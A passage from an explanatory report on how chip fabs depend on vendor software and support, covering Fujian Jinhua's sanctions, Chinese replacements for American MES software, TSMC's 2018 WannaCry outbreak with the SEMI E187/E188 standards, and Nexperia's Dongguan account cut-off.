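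√(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 nm

so the mismatch makes the fab's output 80 percent more variable, even though each chamber is steady. Changing the etching time in one chamber can bring the averages together. It can't correct a chamber that etches faster at the wafer's edge than at its centre, which usually has a cause in the hardware. The toolmaker can compare the chamber with many others of the same design, while a new fab may have only a few.

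This work grows with the fab. If a step needed two chambers at 5,000 wafers a month, it would need 24 at 60,000, and engineers would have to install and match 22 more. Jinhua also had to match its tools to the ones in Tainan, where UMC had developed the process.

#### Connecting the tools to the factory

Host integration, which connects each tool to the MES, is the job a new fab can most easily do without the toolmaker, because the interface it uses, SECS/GEM, is an open standard. The fab still needs the toolmaker's list of messages and alarms for each model, and someone to fix faults in the tool's side of the connection.

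Someone also has to enter the complete production route into the MES. The indictment gives an idea of its size, describing one Micron document that set out the whole process for a 25 nm DRAM chip in 233 pages and another that covered a newer generation in 360. A separate spreadsheet held MES settings for one kind of step, ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon. Toolmakers don't supply a route like this, and Jinhua depended on UMC for it.

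Finally, the toolmaker enables the options the fab has bought, sometimes with a licence key. The bureau had no explicit rule on keys until 2024, and no public account suggests that Jinhua was waiting for a key.

Once the tools work, the fab runs wafers through the whole route, tests the chips, traces the failures to particular steps and tries again. If a batch takes ten weeks to finish, engineers get about five full attempts a year. The work is slow even with every vendor on site. SEMI China reported that a new fab in Guangzhou received its first tools in March 2019, from suppliers including ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and that engineers were still setting up all of them about three months later. Jinhua had less than four months between July, the earliest date Zhang gave for the last tools to arrive, and the listing.

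### An idle line and several attempts to restart it

In November 2018 Jinhua still intended to keep producing. Trucks were delivering chemicals for testing, and the company was looking for equipment in Japan and South Korea. Bloomberg also described the factories as silent, which is hard to reconcile with this activity unless it meant the halted expansion.

Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in early 2019 that Jinhua would halt production by March because it was running out of imported materials. UMC had by then dissolved its DRAM team. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had reportedly gone home. The figure of 300 looks too high, because it is about the size of UMC's whole development team and a UMC spokesman had told Bloomberg that only a small number went to Jinhua.

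The first signs of a revival came almost four years later. In *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, Lu relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Jinhua was refitting the plant to make logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, and that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart production. That December, Manners (2022) noted in *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* that construction had resumed.

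Huawei may have been replacing the missing vendor staff. According to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, Huawei has hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and TSMC, and sends them to help Chinese chipmakers with production problems. It isn't clear whether any of them went to Jinhua.

By 2024 the plan had changed again. Liu and Thurm reported in *Huawei Leads Chinese Effort to Compete With Nvidia’s AI Chips* that a group led by Huawei aimed to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used beside AI processors, by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* names Jinhua as a member of the group.

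The plant's current output is uncertain. In early 2026, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* described another company, CXMT, as China's only mass producer of DRAM. So Jinhua probably hadn't reached mass production, but it could have been making memory in smaller quantities, or logic chips.

The criminal case ended too late to affect the original project. UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a 60 million dollar fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. Jinhua went to trial, and Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reported its acquittal that February, more than five years after the listing. The judge, who heard the case without a jury, found that prosecutors hadn't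 proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An acquittal doesn't remove a company from the Entity List, because the government decides that separately.

### Which loss stopped the fab?

Jinhua's case doesn't prove that a fab can't start up without its vendors' software and engineers, because Jinhua lost several other things in the same week.

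| What Jinhua lost | Likely effect on the pilot line | Likely effect on volume production |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign tools | None | Blocked it, unless Jinhua found substitutes |
| Imported materials | Reportedly stopped it by March 2019 | Blocked it |
| Spare parts | Tools fail one by one | Output falls as tools fail |
| UMC's development work | Wafers run, but the process stays unfinished | Blocked it, unless Jinhua finished the process itself |
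| Toolmakers' engineers | Faults take longer to fix | Delayed it, perhaps by years |
| Updates and licence keys | No reported effect | Unknown |

Three of these losses could each have prevented volume production. If Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had kept their engineers in Jinjiang, Jinhua would still have had only a twelfth of its planned capacity, an unfinished process and dwindling materials. The case can't show how much the loss of recipe support mattered. It shows even less about software, since no account mentions a tool that stopped because of an expired key or a missing update.

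The later withdrawal from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is a rough comparison. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported in October 2022 that the same three American toolmakers were starting to pull staff out of YMTC, which was already China's most advanced memory maker. YMTC kept operating and later expanded. By April 2026 it made more than 10 percent of the world's NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers, according to an unnamed source in Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*.

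Unlike Jinhua, YMTC had working recipes and a trained workforce when the vendors' engineers left. It also didn't depend on a partner like UMC to finish its process, and Chinese toolmakers had had four more years to improve. The comparison supports the idea that a fab is most vulnerable before it has qualified its process, but two fabs aren't enough to prove it.

The evidence on timing is firmer. Applied Materials' engineers left Jinhua on the day of the announcement and ASML's left within days, while the pilot line apparently had enough materials to continue into early 2019. Licence keys issued before a listing keep working until they expire. A listed fab therefore probably loses the vendors' engineers first, and a fab that is still installing its tools has the least time to learn the engineers' work.

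## Replacing American factory-management software in Chinese fabs

Fujian Jinhua lost its vendors before it had a complete production route to manage. A fab in volume production keeps that route in its MES, and in China the software is often American. In 2024, Applied Materials sold 690 million yuan (just under 100 million dollars) of factory software to Chinese chipmakers, 42.5 percent of the market, according to a draft listing document that the Hong Kong stock exchange published in 2026. That market includes software for planning, dispatching, transport control and yield analysis as well as the MES. The document refers to Applied only as Company A, but describes it as an American maker of chip and display equipment, founded in 1967 and listed on Nasdaq, which fits no other company.

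The company seeking the listing is a competitor, Glorysoft (Shanghai). The investment platform Longport calls it Glory, and MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor CIM System Market Research Report 2026* uses the full name. Glorysoft paid the consultancy Frost & Sullivan 540,000 yuan for the study behind the figures. A large foreign share would help Glorysoft show investors how many customers it could still win.

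The 42.5 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. The study gives Applied the same revenue, 690 million yuan, in chip factories alone and in a wider market that also includes display panels, circuit boards and solar cells. Both revenue figures can be right only if Applied sold no such software to Chinese panel makers, but the study lists panels among the industries Applied serves.

The study also seems to undercount Chinese suppliers. It puts the largest one's 2024 revenue from chip factories at 160 million yuan. But Semi-Tech, another Shanghai company seeking a listing, earned 366.7 million yuan from semiconductor customers that year, according to its HKEX draft. Some of that came from business software, resold machines and foreign sales. Subtracting all of Semi-Tech's sales in those three groups, including any to other industries, still leaves about 215 million yuan of factory software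 sold to semiconductor customers in China. Applied's true share would be between about 35 and 41 percent, depending on how much of Semi-Tech's revenue Frost & Sullivan missed.

A year's revenue doesn't show which programs fabs run, either. IBM, which sells an MES called SiView, isn't among the five largest suppliers in the study. A fab that bought SiView years ago might pay IBM very little and still depend completely on the software.

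Glorysoft's June 2026 HKEX draft has newer figures from the same consultancy.

| Supplier | Revenue from chip factories in China, 2024 | Share | Revenue, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 690 million yuan | 42.5% | 727 million yuan | 38% |
| Largest Chinese supplier | 160 million yuan | 9.9% | 242 million yuan | 13% |
| Glorysoft | 79 million yuan | 4.8% | 125 million yuan | 7% |

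Applied's sales grew by 5 percent in 2025, but its share fell because the market grew by about 18 percent and the Chinese suppliers grew even faster.

### How Applied came to own so many systems

Applied entered this business by buying Consilium, a Californian MES company, in a deal completed in December 1998 (Applied Materials, 1998). Tech Monitor put the price at about 42 million dollars in stock and described Consilium as struggling. But Consilium's older product, WorkStream, was in use at about 300 factories, according to Applied Materials (2000). Its newer product, FAB300, was for the 300 mm fabs that chipmakers were then planning.

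Intel agreed to license FAB300 in October 2001, after an evaluation that lasted several years, according to Semiconductor Digest (2001). Installing an MES could also take years. Mouli (2005) reports in *Next generation manufacturing execution system (mes) enabling fully integrated fab automation* that Intel spent three years developing and integrating a new MES for its 300 mm development fab in Oregon.

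Applied made its second large purchase in March 2007, when it bought Brooks Software for $125 million in cash (Applied Materials, 2007). Brooks had two widely used systems, FACTORYworks and PROMIS. *Applied Materials Acquires Brooks Software* (Design World, 2006) adds that the deal gave Applied dispatching, transport control and process control, so it could sell a fab nearly all the software above the tool level.

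The US Department of Justice asked for more information about the deal, as Semiconductor Digest (2007) reported, and Ireland's regulator opened a full investigation. In *Merger Notification M/06/087*, published by the CCPC, the Irish officials examined each occasion on which a chipmaker had sought a new MES. They asked who had supplied the chipmaker's earlier fabs and why it wanted a new system. These questions made sense because customers rarely change their MES, and a supplier that wins one fab has a good chance of winning the next. Ireland cleared the purchase on 6 February 2007, according to the CCPC's case record, *Applied Materials, Inc./Brooks Software* (2006).

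IBM's SiView is the main American alternative. On its product page, *Modernize your global semiconductor manufacturing to be more intelligent and advanced*, IBM advertises about 200 ready-made fab scenarios for working with tools, transport and other programs. Separate modules control the movement of wafer carriers and reticles. The scenarios shorten the work for a new fab, but an existing fab that switches to SiView still has to reproduce whatever its engineers built around the previous system.

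### What a replacement has to reproduce

Nagesh and Ward, who worked for Consilium, describe the MES in *Intelligent second-generation MES solutions for 300mm fabs* as the hub of all the software in a fab. They say it should track where every wafer is and keep a complete history of every tool. As a rough example of how much information that involves, suppose a fab starts 40,000 wafers a month in batches of 25, and each batch goes through 1,200 steps over two and a half months. The fab would then have 4,000 batches in progress and complete about 64,000 steps a day, or 44 a minute.

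The production route is the largest body of data to move. Glorysoft's business chapter in the HKEX draft gives 1,000 to 1,500 steps for a 300 mm fab, and Semi-Tech gives up to 2,000. For each step, the MES stores which tools may do the work, which recipe each tool should use, what the measurements should show, how soon the next step must follow, and what to do with a batch that fails. Most fabs make many products, each with its own route, often in several versions.

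The links to recipes need special care because a mistake there may not trigger an alarm. If the new MES points an etch step to last year's version of a recipe, the tool will accept the command and etch the wafers wrongly.

The fab also has to carry over each batch's history, as well as its current location. Some fabs send a batch back to the same scanner for several layers, because two scanners distort the image slightly differently. Run-to-run controllers need a record of which chamber processed the wafers earlier. Carmakers may ask years later which tools made a faulty chip.

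The new MES must also connect to the fab's tools, and Glorysoft counts more than 300 types of equipment in such a fab. If connecting and testing each type took two weeks, 300 types would take one engineer 600 weeks, or about 12 years. The fab can avoid most of this work if it keeps its existing equipment-integration programs and connects them to the new MES. That is harder if the same vendor supplied those programs and the old MES, since the two may communicate through the vendor's proprietary messages.

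Custom rules are probably the hardest part to estimate. Over the years, engineers add exceptions, such as keeping one product out of a particular furnace after cleaning or giving a certain customer's wafers an extra inspection. Some of these rules exist only in program code, and the person who wrote them may have left.

The fab has to make all these changes while running day and night. Even moving the same MES to a new operating system can be a large job. *Manufacturing Execution System (MES) operating system migration to integrate leading-edge methodologies* (Best, 2002) describes how the American memory maker Dominion Semiconductor moved its MES from IBM's OS/2 to IBM's version of Unix five years after installing it.

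### A migration, step by step

A fab that wants to avoid a long shutdown would usually work in roughly this order:

1. **List everything the old MES does.** Engineers record the routes, rules, reports and connections, including the ones nobody documented.

2. **Rebuild the routes and rules in the new MES.** Programs can convert much of the data, but process engineers have to check the result. They also have to keep both versions up to date, because the fab goes on changing its routes in the meantime.

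3. **Test the connections.** The team first uses simulated tools, then real ones during scheduled maintenance.

4. **Copy the batch history.** The bulk can go across early, followed by regular updates until the day of the switch.

5. **Run both systems together.** The new MES receives the same reports from the tools and works out what it would do next, but only the old one sends commands. Engineers investigate every difference.

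6. **Hand over control.** The fab can switch everything at once in a planned pause, or move one group of tools at a time. The second way limits the damage from an error, but batches then cross between two systems many times along the route.

7. **Keep the old system ready.** If the new one fails, the fab needs a way back that includes whatever happened after the switch.

The fifth step takes a long time because the acceptable error rate is low. To be 95 percent confident that the new MES makes fewer than one mistake per million steps, engineers need to see about three million steps without a mistake. At 64,000 steps a day, that takes 47 days, and every correction to the program may restart part of the count. A system that made one mistake per million steps would still make one about every 16 days.

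Semi-Tech describes one such replacement at a Chinese maker of insulated-gate bipolar transistors, which are power switches used in trains and electric cars. It ran its PlantU MES alongside the old system, which came from a well-known international company, until PlantU had taken over all the functions and connections. Semi-Tech reports that the production line never stopped. It doesn't name the customer or the old vendor, or say how long the replacement took.

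Semi-Tech's five largest completed contracts for factory software took between 11 and 20 months from signing to acceptance, though the company doesn't say which of them, if any, replaced an older system. The claim of zero downtime comes from the seller. It is plausible for a power-chip factory, but a factory making advanced logic or memory would have more process steps and tighter limits, so more could go wrong.

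The price of the software is a small part of the decision. The largest of those five contracts was worth 42 million yuan, roughly 6 million dollars. If the fab in the example earned 2,000 dollars per wafer, it would lose about 2.7 million dollars of output per day of downtime, so a stoppage of little more than two days would cost as much as the software.

### What Chinese suppliers have delivered

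Glorysoft began with easier factories. According to the company history in its HKEX filing, it delivered its first MES for chip packaging in 2009 and launched one for processing 200 mm wafers in 2010. In 2020, it replaced a foreign factory system at a display-panel plant, where large glass sheets go through some of the same kinds of steps as wafers.

Glorysoft's main claim concerns a 300 mm fab with an 18 nm process. It won the contract in 2021 and says it delivered the whole factory system, including the MES, in early 2023, so the job took between one and a little over two years. Glorysoft calls this a domestic substitution, which could mean that it replaced a working foreign system, or only that a new fab chose Chinese software instead of imported software. Supplying a new fab would be much easier. Glorysoft doesn't name the customer, but the fab may make DRAM, because memory makers use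 labels like 18 nm more often than logic foundries do.

Semi-Tech says that by the end of 2025 it had supplied software to 22 fabs that process 300 mm wafers, and that it helped a customer build China's first wafer fab to run entirely on Chinese factory software. Semi-Tech sells its programs separately, so the 22 may include fabs that bought only a yield-analysis program.

Two of its case studies involve whole factories. At a 300 mm fab for car chips, Semi-Tech supplied the MES and a dozen other programs. The fab began operating in the seventh month and was running all 100 units, presumably tools, by the tenth. At another fab, which makes image sensors and logic chips, Semi-Tech adapted its software to a Chinese database. This matters because a fab that replaces an American MES may still store its data in an American database (FAB300, for instance, used Oracle's) and need a licence for that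 too.

Few adopters have been publicly named. An earlier version of Glorysoft's HKEX draft, with accounts up to April 2025, listed SMIC's Beijing company as a long-term partner. The same passage in the June 2026 version names no partners. One possible reason for withholding names is that SMIC is on the Entity List, and a supplier that advertises its work there might attract American attention. The earlier passage is evidence that SMIC Beijing bought something from Glorysoft, but not that it runs production on Glorysoft's MES.

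The two companies' market figures also give different impressions of China's progress. In Glorysoft's study, Chinese suppliers took about 60 percent of the wider market covering chips, panels, circuit boards and solar cells in 2025. Semi-Tech cites a study by another consultancy, CIC, in which international companies held more than 80 percent of its market in 2024. The figures could both be correct, because CIC's market is about 15 times larger and covers many other industries. Glorysoft's narrower figures are more relevant to a fab choosing an MES.

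### The validation deadlock

Glorysoft's document describes a "validation deadlock" in which fabs prefer foreign systems that already work elsewhere, so Chinese suppliers get few chances to test theirs in real production. Their systems therefore remain unproven, which gives the next fab the same reason to refuse them.

Each fab's caution is reasonable, because the first to adopt a new MES has to deal with its faults, while later customers get a better product without that trouble. Semi-Tech already uses AI to write and improve code, but better programming doesn't solve this problem. Many faults appear only when the system has to handle thousands of batches, broken tools and impatient engineers at once.

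The suppliers' records suggest ways around the problem. Both have sold to factories where errors cost less. Glorysoft started with packaging plants, and Semi-Tech's published replacement was at a power-chip maker. New fabs are also better candidates than old ones, because they increase production gradually and have no working system to lose. A large fab can keep its existing MES and try a Chinese yield-analysis program first.

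Beijing helps to cover the first customer's risk by subsidising factory software and encouraging manufacturers to buy Chinese products. Chinese suppliers also generally charge less than foreign ones. The threat of export controls may matter most, because a fab choosing between a reliable foreign MES and a risky Chinese one now has to consider the chance of losing the foreign one.

However, Chinese software may be no easier to replace. Semi-Tech tells investors that its systems create "high switching costs" for customers. A fab that switches to Chinese software gains protection against US government action but will probably depend just as heavily on its new supplier.

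### Transport software

Most 300 mm fabs carry wafers on small vehicles that hang from rails under the ceiling. A separate controller, one level below the material control system, steers the vehicles and keeps them from colliding. The vehicle maker, usually Murata Machinery or Daifuku of Japan, supplies this controller.

A fab can replace the material control system much as it replaces an MES, because the industry has standard messages for it. IBM's transport module for SiView uses SECS/GEM, and Semi-Tech sells a Chinese alternative that reroutes carriers around congestion. The vehicle controller is more like a tool controller, because a fab that lost it would probably need new vehicles and perhaps new rails.

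American export rules apply less directly to these Japanese suppliers. Semi-Tech's image-sensor customer already had Chinese vehicles when it installed the new MES, but Semi-Tech doesn't report how fast they run or how often they break down.

### Renewals and support so far

It is unclear whether any vendor has refused to renew or support a Chinese fab's MES. Glorysoft cites data security and poor compatibility with Chinese tools as reasons for replacing imports, but doesn't mention a refusal. Semi-Tech lists geopolitical risk among the reasons for buying Chinese software, but its power-chip customer switched because the old MES couldn't keep up with rising production. Both companies would benefit from publicising a refusal, so their silence is some evidence that refusals are rare. The evidence is weak because a fab that had lost support might well ask its new supplier to keep quiet.

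Applied's higher sales in 2025 make a general withdrawal very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about fabs on the Entity List, because Applied would normally need an export licence to send those fabs new versions or renewal keys. SMIC joined the list in 2020 and YMTC in 2022, and both are still producing, so neither can have gone without an MES for long. The two companies may hold perpetual software licences, their vendors may have export licences, or they may have changed systems without announcing it.

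A fab that received a refusal would need time more than money. If a replacement took 11 to 20 months, as Semi-Tech's five projects did, a yearly key with the average six months left would run out 5 to 14 months before the new system was ready. A three-year key, with 18 months left on average, would last long enough for three of those five projects. With a perpetual licence, the fab could keep using the old MES while testing the new one, for as long as it could keep the old servers working.

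## TSMC in 2018: a virus on unpatched tool computers

A fab that runs old software without updates leaves that software's security flaws unfixed. In August 2018, a computer virus exploited one such flaw at TSMC and stopped tools in several of its Taiwanese fabs for up to three days. Microsoft had published an update that fixed the flaw nearly 17 months earlier. The outbreak shows the damage that missing updates can allow, but not how a fab copes when a vendor refuses to supply them.

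### From one new tool to three cities

On the evening of Friday 3 August, TSMC's staff installed the software for a new tool and connected it to the company's network. They had skipped a required virus scan on an isolated system, according to Chen, who covered TSMC's press conference for the Taipei Times. In its annual report, TSMC described new equipment that already contained the virus, and a spokesperson quoted by Manufacturing Dive said the same. Some journalists reported instead that the virus came with a new program, perhaps because "tool" can also mean software. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to name the tool or its supplier.

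The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had hit more than 200,000 users worldwide the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. WannaCry exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Without anyone opening a file, an infected computer finds others with the same flaw and copies the virus to them, and they then do the same.

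Many of TSMC's tool computers ran Windows 7 without the patch. NetSec.news' *Recent WannaCry Attack on Chip Manufacturer Expected to Cost $170 Million* quotes a company statement that the virus infected fab tools, the automated transport systems and related computers. The infected machines kept restarting, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virus shuts down TSMC factories impacting chip production*. WannaCry usually encrypts files and demands payment, but Wei said that it had encrypted none of TSMC's data and that nobody had asked for a ransom.

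TSMC said the affected tools became inoperable, so operators apparently couldn't run them from the tools' own panels either. The restarting computers probably also ran those panels or part of the tool controller.

Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018) reports infections at sites in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan. SemiMedia's trade report *Infected by computer virus, TSMC production lines were shut down* (2018) adds that the virus started at Fab 12 in Hsinchu and spread to Fabs 15 and 14. TSMC admitted in its annual report that its firewalls had not contained the virus.

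TSMC had about 80 percent of the affected tools working again by two o'clock on Sunday afternoon (TSMC, 2018) and the rest by Monday 6 August, according to the company's accounts. The fabs making 7 nm chips, its most advanced at the time, took the longest, possibly because tighter tolerances require more checks before a tool can go back to work.

### What the outbreak cost

On the Sunday, TSMC expected the outbreak to reduce its third-quarter revenue by about 3 percent, or roughly 255 million dollars based on its own revenue forecast. The next day it lowered the estimate to 2 percent, about 170 million dollars.

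Both estimates mostly measured late deliveries, which TSMC expected to make up by the end of the year. TSMC (2018) reported with its quarterly results that it had made up about 75 percent of the affected shipments before the quarter ended.

The final loss was 2.596 billion Taiwan dollars (85 million US dollars), slightly less than one day's revenue. This was 1 percent of the quarter's forecast revenue, which agrees with TSMC's prediction on the Sunday that its gross margin would fall by one percentage point. The accounts give only a total, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from scrapped wafers.

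TSMC had to bear the loss itself. Its chief financial officer, Lora Ho, said insurers covered only the theft of customers' personal data. She also said TSMC owed customers no penalties for late delivery.

### Why tool computers go unpatched

Wei called the outbreak "purely our negligence", but he also said that TSMC needs its equipment suppliers' help to patch Windows 7 on its tools and can do it only when the tools aren't running, limits that more careful staff couldn't have removed.

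The supplier has to test each patch because a change to Windows can disrupt the control software. A patch might slow a program that has to respond to a sensor within milliseconds, disable an old driver that operates a robot, or turn off the file-sharing service that a tool uses to send its logs to the factory. The fab can't easily check the compiled software for these problems in advance. A supplier with ten versions of its software in use may have to repeat the tests on all ten.

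The fab then has to stop the tool, install the patch and check that the tool still works. A Windows patch doesn't change the recipe, but engineers may want to run test wafers, and if the results change, they could have to qualify the recipe again.

If a fab has 2,000 tools and patching takes each one out of production for four hours, one round of patches would cost 17.6 million dollars at the 2,200 dollars an hour that PDF Solutions assumes for tool time. Monthly rounds would cost about 211 million dollars a year, well over twice what TSMC lost in the outbreak. Fabs can avoid much of this cost by patching during scheduled maintenance, but the tools then stay exposed until their next service.

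That doesn't fully excuse TSMC. WannaCry had been notorious since May 2017, so a fab could have given this patch priority over the others.

Some tools can't receive patches because their operating system is too old. SEMI's *Legacy Software Is Not an IT Issue* (2022), by a member of the group that drafted the industry's first security standard for tools, says a tool can last up to 40 years, while patches for its operating system typically stop after four to six. A fab usually runs at least 20 operating system versions, and one or two lose support each year. Microsoft stopped patching Windows XP in 2014, yet toolmakers were still installing it on new tools in 2022.

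A fab can't simply install a newer version of Windows on a tool, because the tool's control software may not run on it. The toolmaker would have to adapt the software and test it again, possibly for a model it no longer sells. It may prefer to sell a new tool, and the fab's managers may see no reason to pay for an upgrade while the old tool still makes good wafers.

The problem has continued since the outbreak. Electronic Design's *Protecting Legacy OS in Semiconductor Fab Operations* (2024) describes specialised equipment whose old operating systems are very hard to secure and impossible to patch. It argues that the companies behind those systems should take more responsibility for maintaining them. There is less evidence about flaws in particular chipmaking tools, partly because fabs and toolmakers gain little by publicising them.

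### What a fab can do without the toolmaker

A fab can protect a vulnerable computer without changing anything on it.

| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on a virus like WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a new tool before connecting it | The fab | Finds a known virus before it spreads |
| Divide the network with firewalls | The fab | Confines the virus to one group of tools |
| Filter the traffic to an old tool | The fab, usually with a security company's product | Blocks messages that exploit a known flaw |
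| Allow only approved programs on the tool | The fab and usually the toolmaker | Stops an unknown program from running |
| Patch Windows | The toolmaker tests and the fab installs | Removes the flaw |
| Move to a newer Windows | The toolmaker | Makes new patches available again |

Dividing the network works well in a fab because most tools need to exchange messages with the factory's computers but not with each other. Suppose a fab has 400 unpatched tools. On an undivided network, one infected tool could spread the virus to all of them. If firewalls divide the fab into 20 groups with 20 unpatched tools each, the virus can reach only 20. To limit the damage that much by patching alone, the fab would have to patch 380 of the 400.

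The choice of groups matters too. If all the scanners are in one group, a virus there can still stop the whole fab.

An allow-list is a list of approved connections or programs, and the fab's computers block everything else. SEMI's article warns that a software update may reset a tool to its default settings and erase a list stored on it. The fab can avoid this by keeping a list of approved connections on a separate firewall in front of the tool, but the firewall doesn't protect against an infected USB stick or a service engineer's laptop plugged directly into the tool.

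Filtering the traffic to a tool is sometimes called virtual patching. Manufacturing Dive lists it among the main protections that fabs adopted after 2018, along with divided networks and stricter inspection of incoming equipment. Its account relies heavily on the head of TXOne Networks, a Taiwanese company that sells such products to TSMC. The filter needs new rules as researchers discover new flaws, so the fab depends less on the toolmaker and more on a security company.

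TSMC could make most of its changes alone. It introduced an automated system to stop staff from installing unprotected tools, and strengthened the firewalls between tools and between fabs. Wei said the system would block any unverified machine from the network, so safety would no longer depend on someone remembering to run a scan.

A fab that has lost its toolmaker's support could use the same protections. If Microsoft still provides patches, the fab could also install them without the toolmaker's tests, trying each one on a single tool first. This would be riskier than usual because the toolmaker wouldn't help if the tool failed to restart. Flaws in the controller software itself are harder to deal with because only the toolmaker can readily fix them, and it may need an export licence to send the fix.

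A fab without vendor support would probably also recover more slowly. TSMC was on good terms with its suppliers and had its tools back within three days. Without support, a fab would need its own clean copy of the software for every model of tool, made before the infection. If it also had to replace a computer, it might need a new licence key.

### SEMI E187 and E188

The outbreak led TSMC to press for common security rules for tools. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Advances Democratic Supply Chain Cybersecurity* dates the start of this work to 2019. SEMI published the E187 standard in January 2022, after three rounds of voting, and E188 a month later.

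E187 covers the design of new tools. TSMC's Leon Chang and Ares Cho of ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute, led the group that wrote it, according to Amano's *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*. Its 12 requirements cover four areas: the operating system, network security, protection of the tool's computers, and monitoring. Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance* lists patch management among the requirements. A tool must also keep its security logs for at least a month so engineers can trace how a virus got in, DIGITIMES explains in *SEMI releases cybersecurity reference architecture for semiconductor manufacturing environment*.

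E188 deals more directly with what went wrong at TSMC. Suppliers must scan tools for viruses before shipping them and also scan the devices their engineers use for maintenance. The standard covers installation, upgrades, support and repairs such as replacing a hard disk. It excludes the MES and the material control system, according to Kontron AIS's *Specification for Malware Free Equipment Integration*, so the fab has to protect those systems in other ways.

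In October 2024, SEMI added E191, a standard for tools to report the name and version of the operating system on each of their networked computers. SEMI's decision to standardise such basic information suggests that many fabs had no reliable list of what their tools were running.

All three standards are voluntary, so they bind suppliers mainly through purchase contracts. In 2023, TSMC began requiring new tools it buys to comply with E187. The first two suppliers to pass an independent check were Taiwanese companies, Gallant Precision Machining and Contrel Technology. Jing (2026), in *Taiwan manufacturers advance OT security under supply chain pressure*, credits customers' audits with putting Taiwanese manufacturers ahead of the island's other industries in factory security.

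Formal certification is much newer. Taiwan's digital ministry announced a programme in December 2025 and issued the detailed rules in March 2026. That August, TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* reported that a Taiwanese institute had become the first laboratory certified to test tools against E187. In 2025, Manufacturing Dive had already called E187 certification a baseline expectation for suppliers to fabs worldwide, which seems premature. In the United States, the federal standards agency, NIST (2026), released a second draft of its security guidance for chipmakers on 2 December. That guidance will also be voluntary.

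The Taiwanese certificates could discourage some patches. The Administration for Digital Industries' *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026) requires suppliers to report any modification to a certified tool, however small. If the change significantly affects the tool's security functions, a laboratory must retest the tool. Read literally, the rule could require a report for every Windows patch, but the certification bodies will set the detailed procedures and may treat routine patches more leniently.

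Another weakness, which Cho acknowledges in *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development*, is that the standard is too general to set suitable requirements for both simple and complex tools. The group is working on a second version, which may require firewalls inside tools and a list of the software components in each one. With such a list, a fab could check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its tools without waiting to hear from the toolmaker.

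E187 helps much less with tools that fabs already own. A certificate lasts three years and the certifier can extend it only once, but a tool may run for decades. The fab will still need firewalls around the tool long after its last patch.

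## Nexperia in 2025 and 2026: a Chinese plant cut off from its parent's systems

TSMC's tools stopped in 2018 because a virus infected their computers. Staff can also lose access to working software if whoever manages their accounts closes them. In March 2026, managers of Nexperia's chip plant in Dongguan, in southern China, reported that head office had closed staff accounts there.

The Dongguan plant belongs to Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech Technology. Nexperia makes more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and simple logic chips a year. Its fabs in Hamburg and Manchester process the wafers. The Dongguan plant cuts finished wafers into separate chips, mounts each chip on a metal frame, seals it in plastic and tests it. Because the plant doesn't process wafers, the case is only limited evidence about fabs.

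### How the company split

At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to take control of Nexperia, citing national security. China responded on 4 October by banning exports of certain parts made by Nexperia's Chinese unit, according to Bloomberg's *China Puts Export Controls on Nexperia After Dutch Takeover* (2025) and Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China unit tells staff to ignore Dutch parent* (2025). Three days later, a Dutch court upheld the suspension of Nexperia's chief executive and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian. The Chinese unit then stopped following instructions from headquarters, and on 26 October headquarters stopped sending it wafers.

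The Dutch government later shelved its order after talks in Beijing, as Bits&Chips' *Nexperia parent accuses Dutch unit of plotting supply chain break with China* reported, and China let exports resume under conditions. But the court ruling remained in force, and the company was still split.

### The accounts disabled on 3 March

On 15 October 2025, rumours were already circulating that headquarters had stopped paying Chinese staff and blocked their system access. An employee contradicted this, saying salaries had arrived on time and work was continuing as normal.

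The documented cut-off came almost five months later. Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026) describes a notice the Chinese unit sent to customers on 6 March. According to the notice, headquarters disabled the office accounts of all staff in China at 7.02 p.m. on 3 March. They could no longer use Office 365 (Microsoft's email and document service) or SAP (business-planning software for orders, stock and accounts).

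Large companies usually keep their employees' identities in one central directory, and many programs check each sign-in against it. An administrator who disables a person's entry locks that person out of all those programs without changing the programs or their data. Neither side has described Nexperia's directory, but the notice is consistent with this arrangement. The vendors probably couldn't have helped, because their customer would normally be the parent company.

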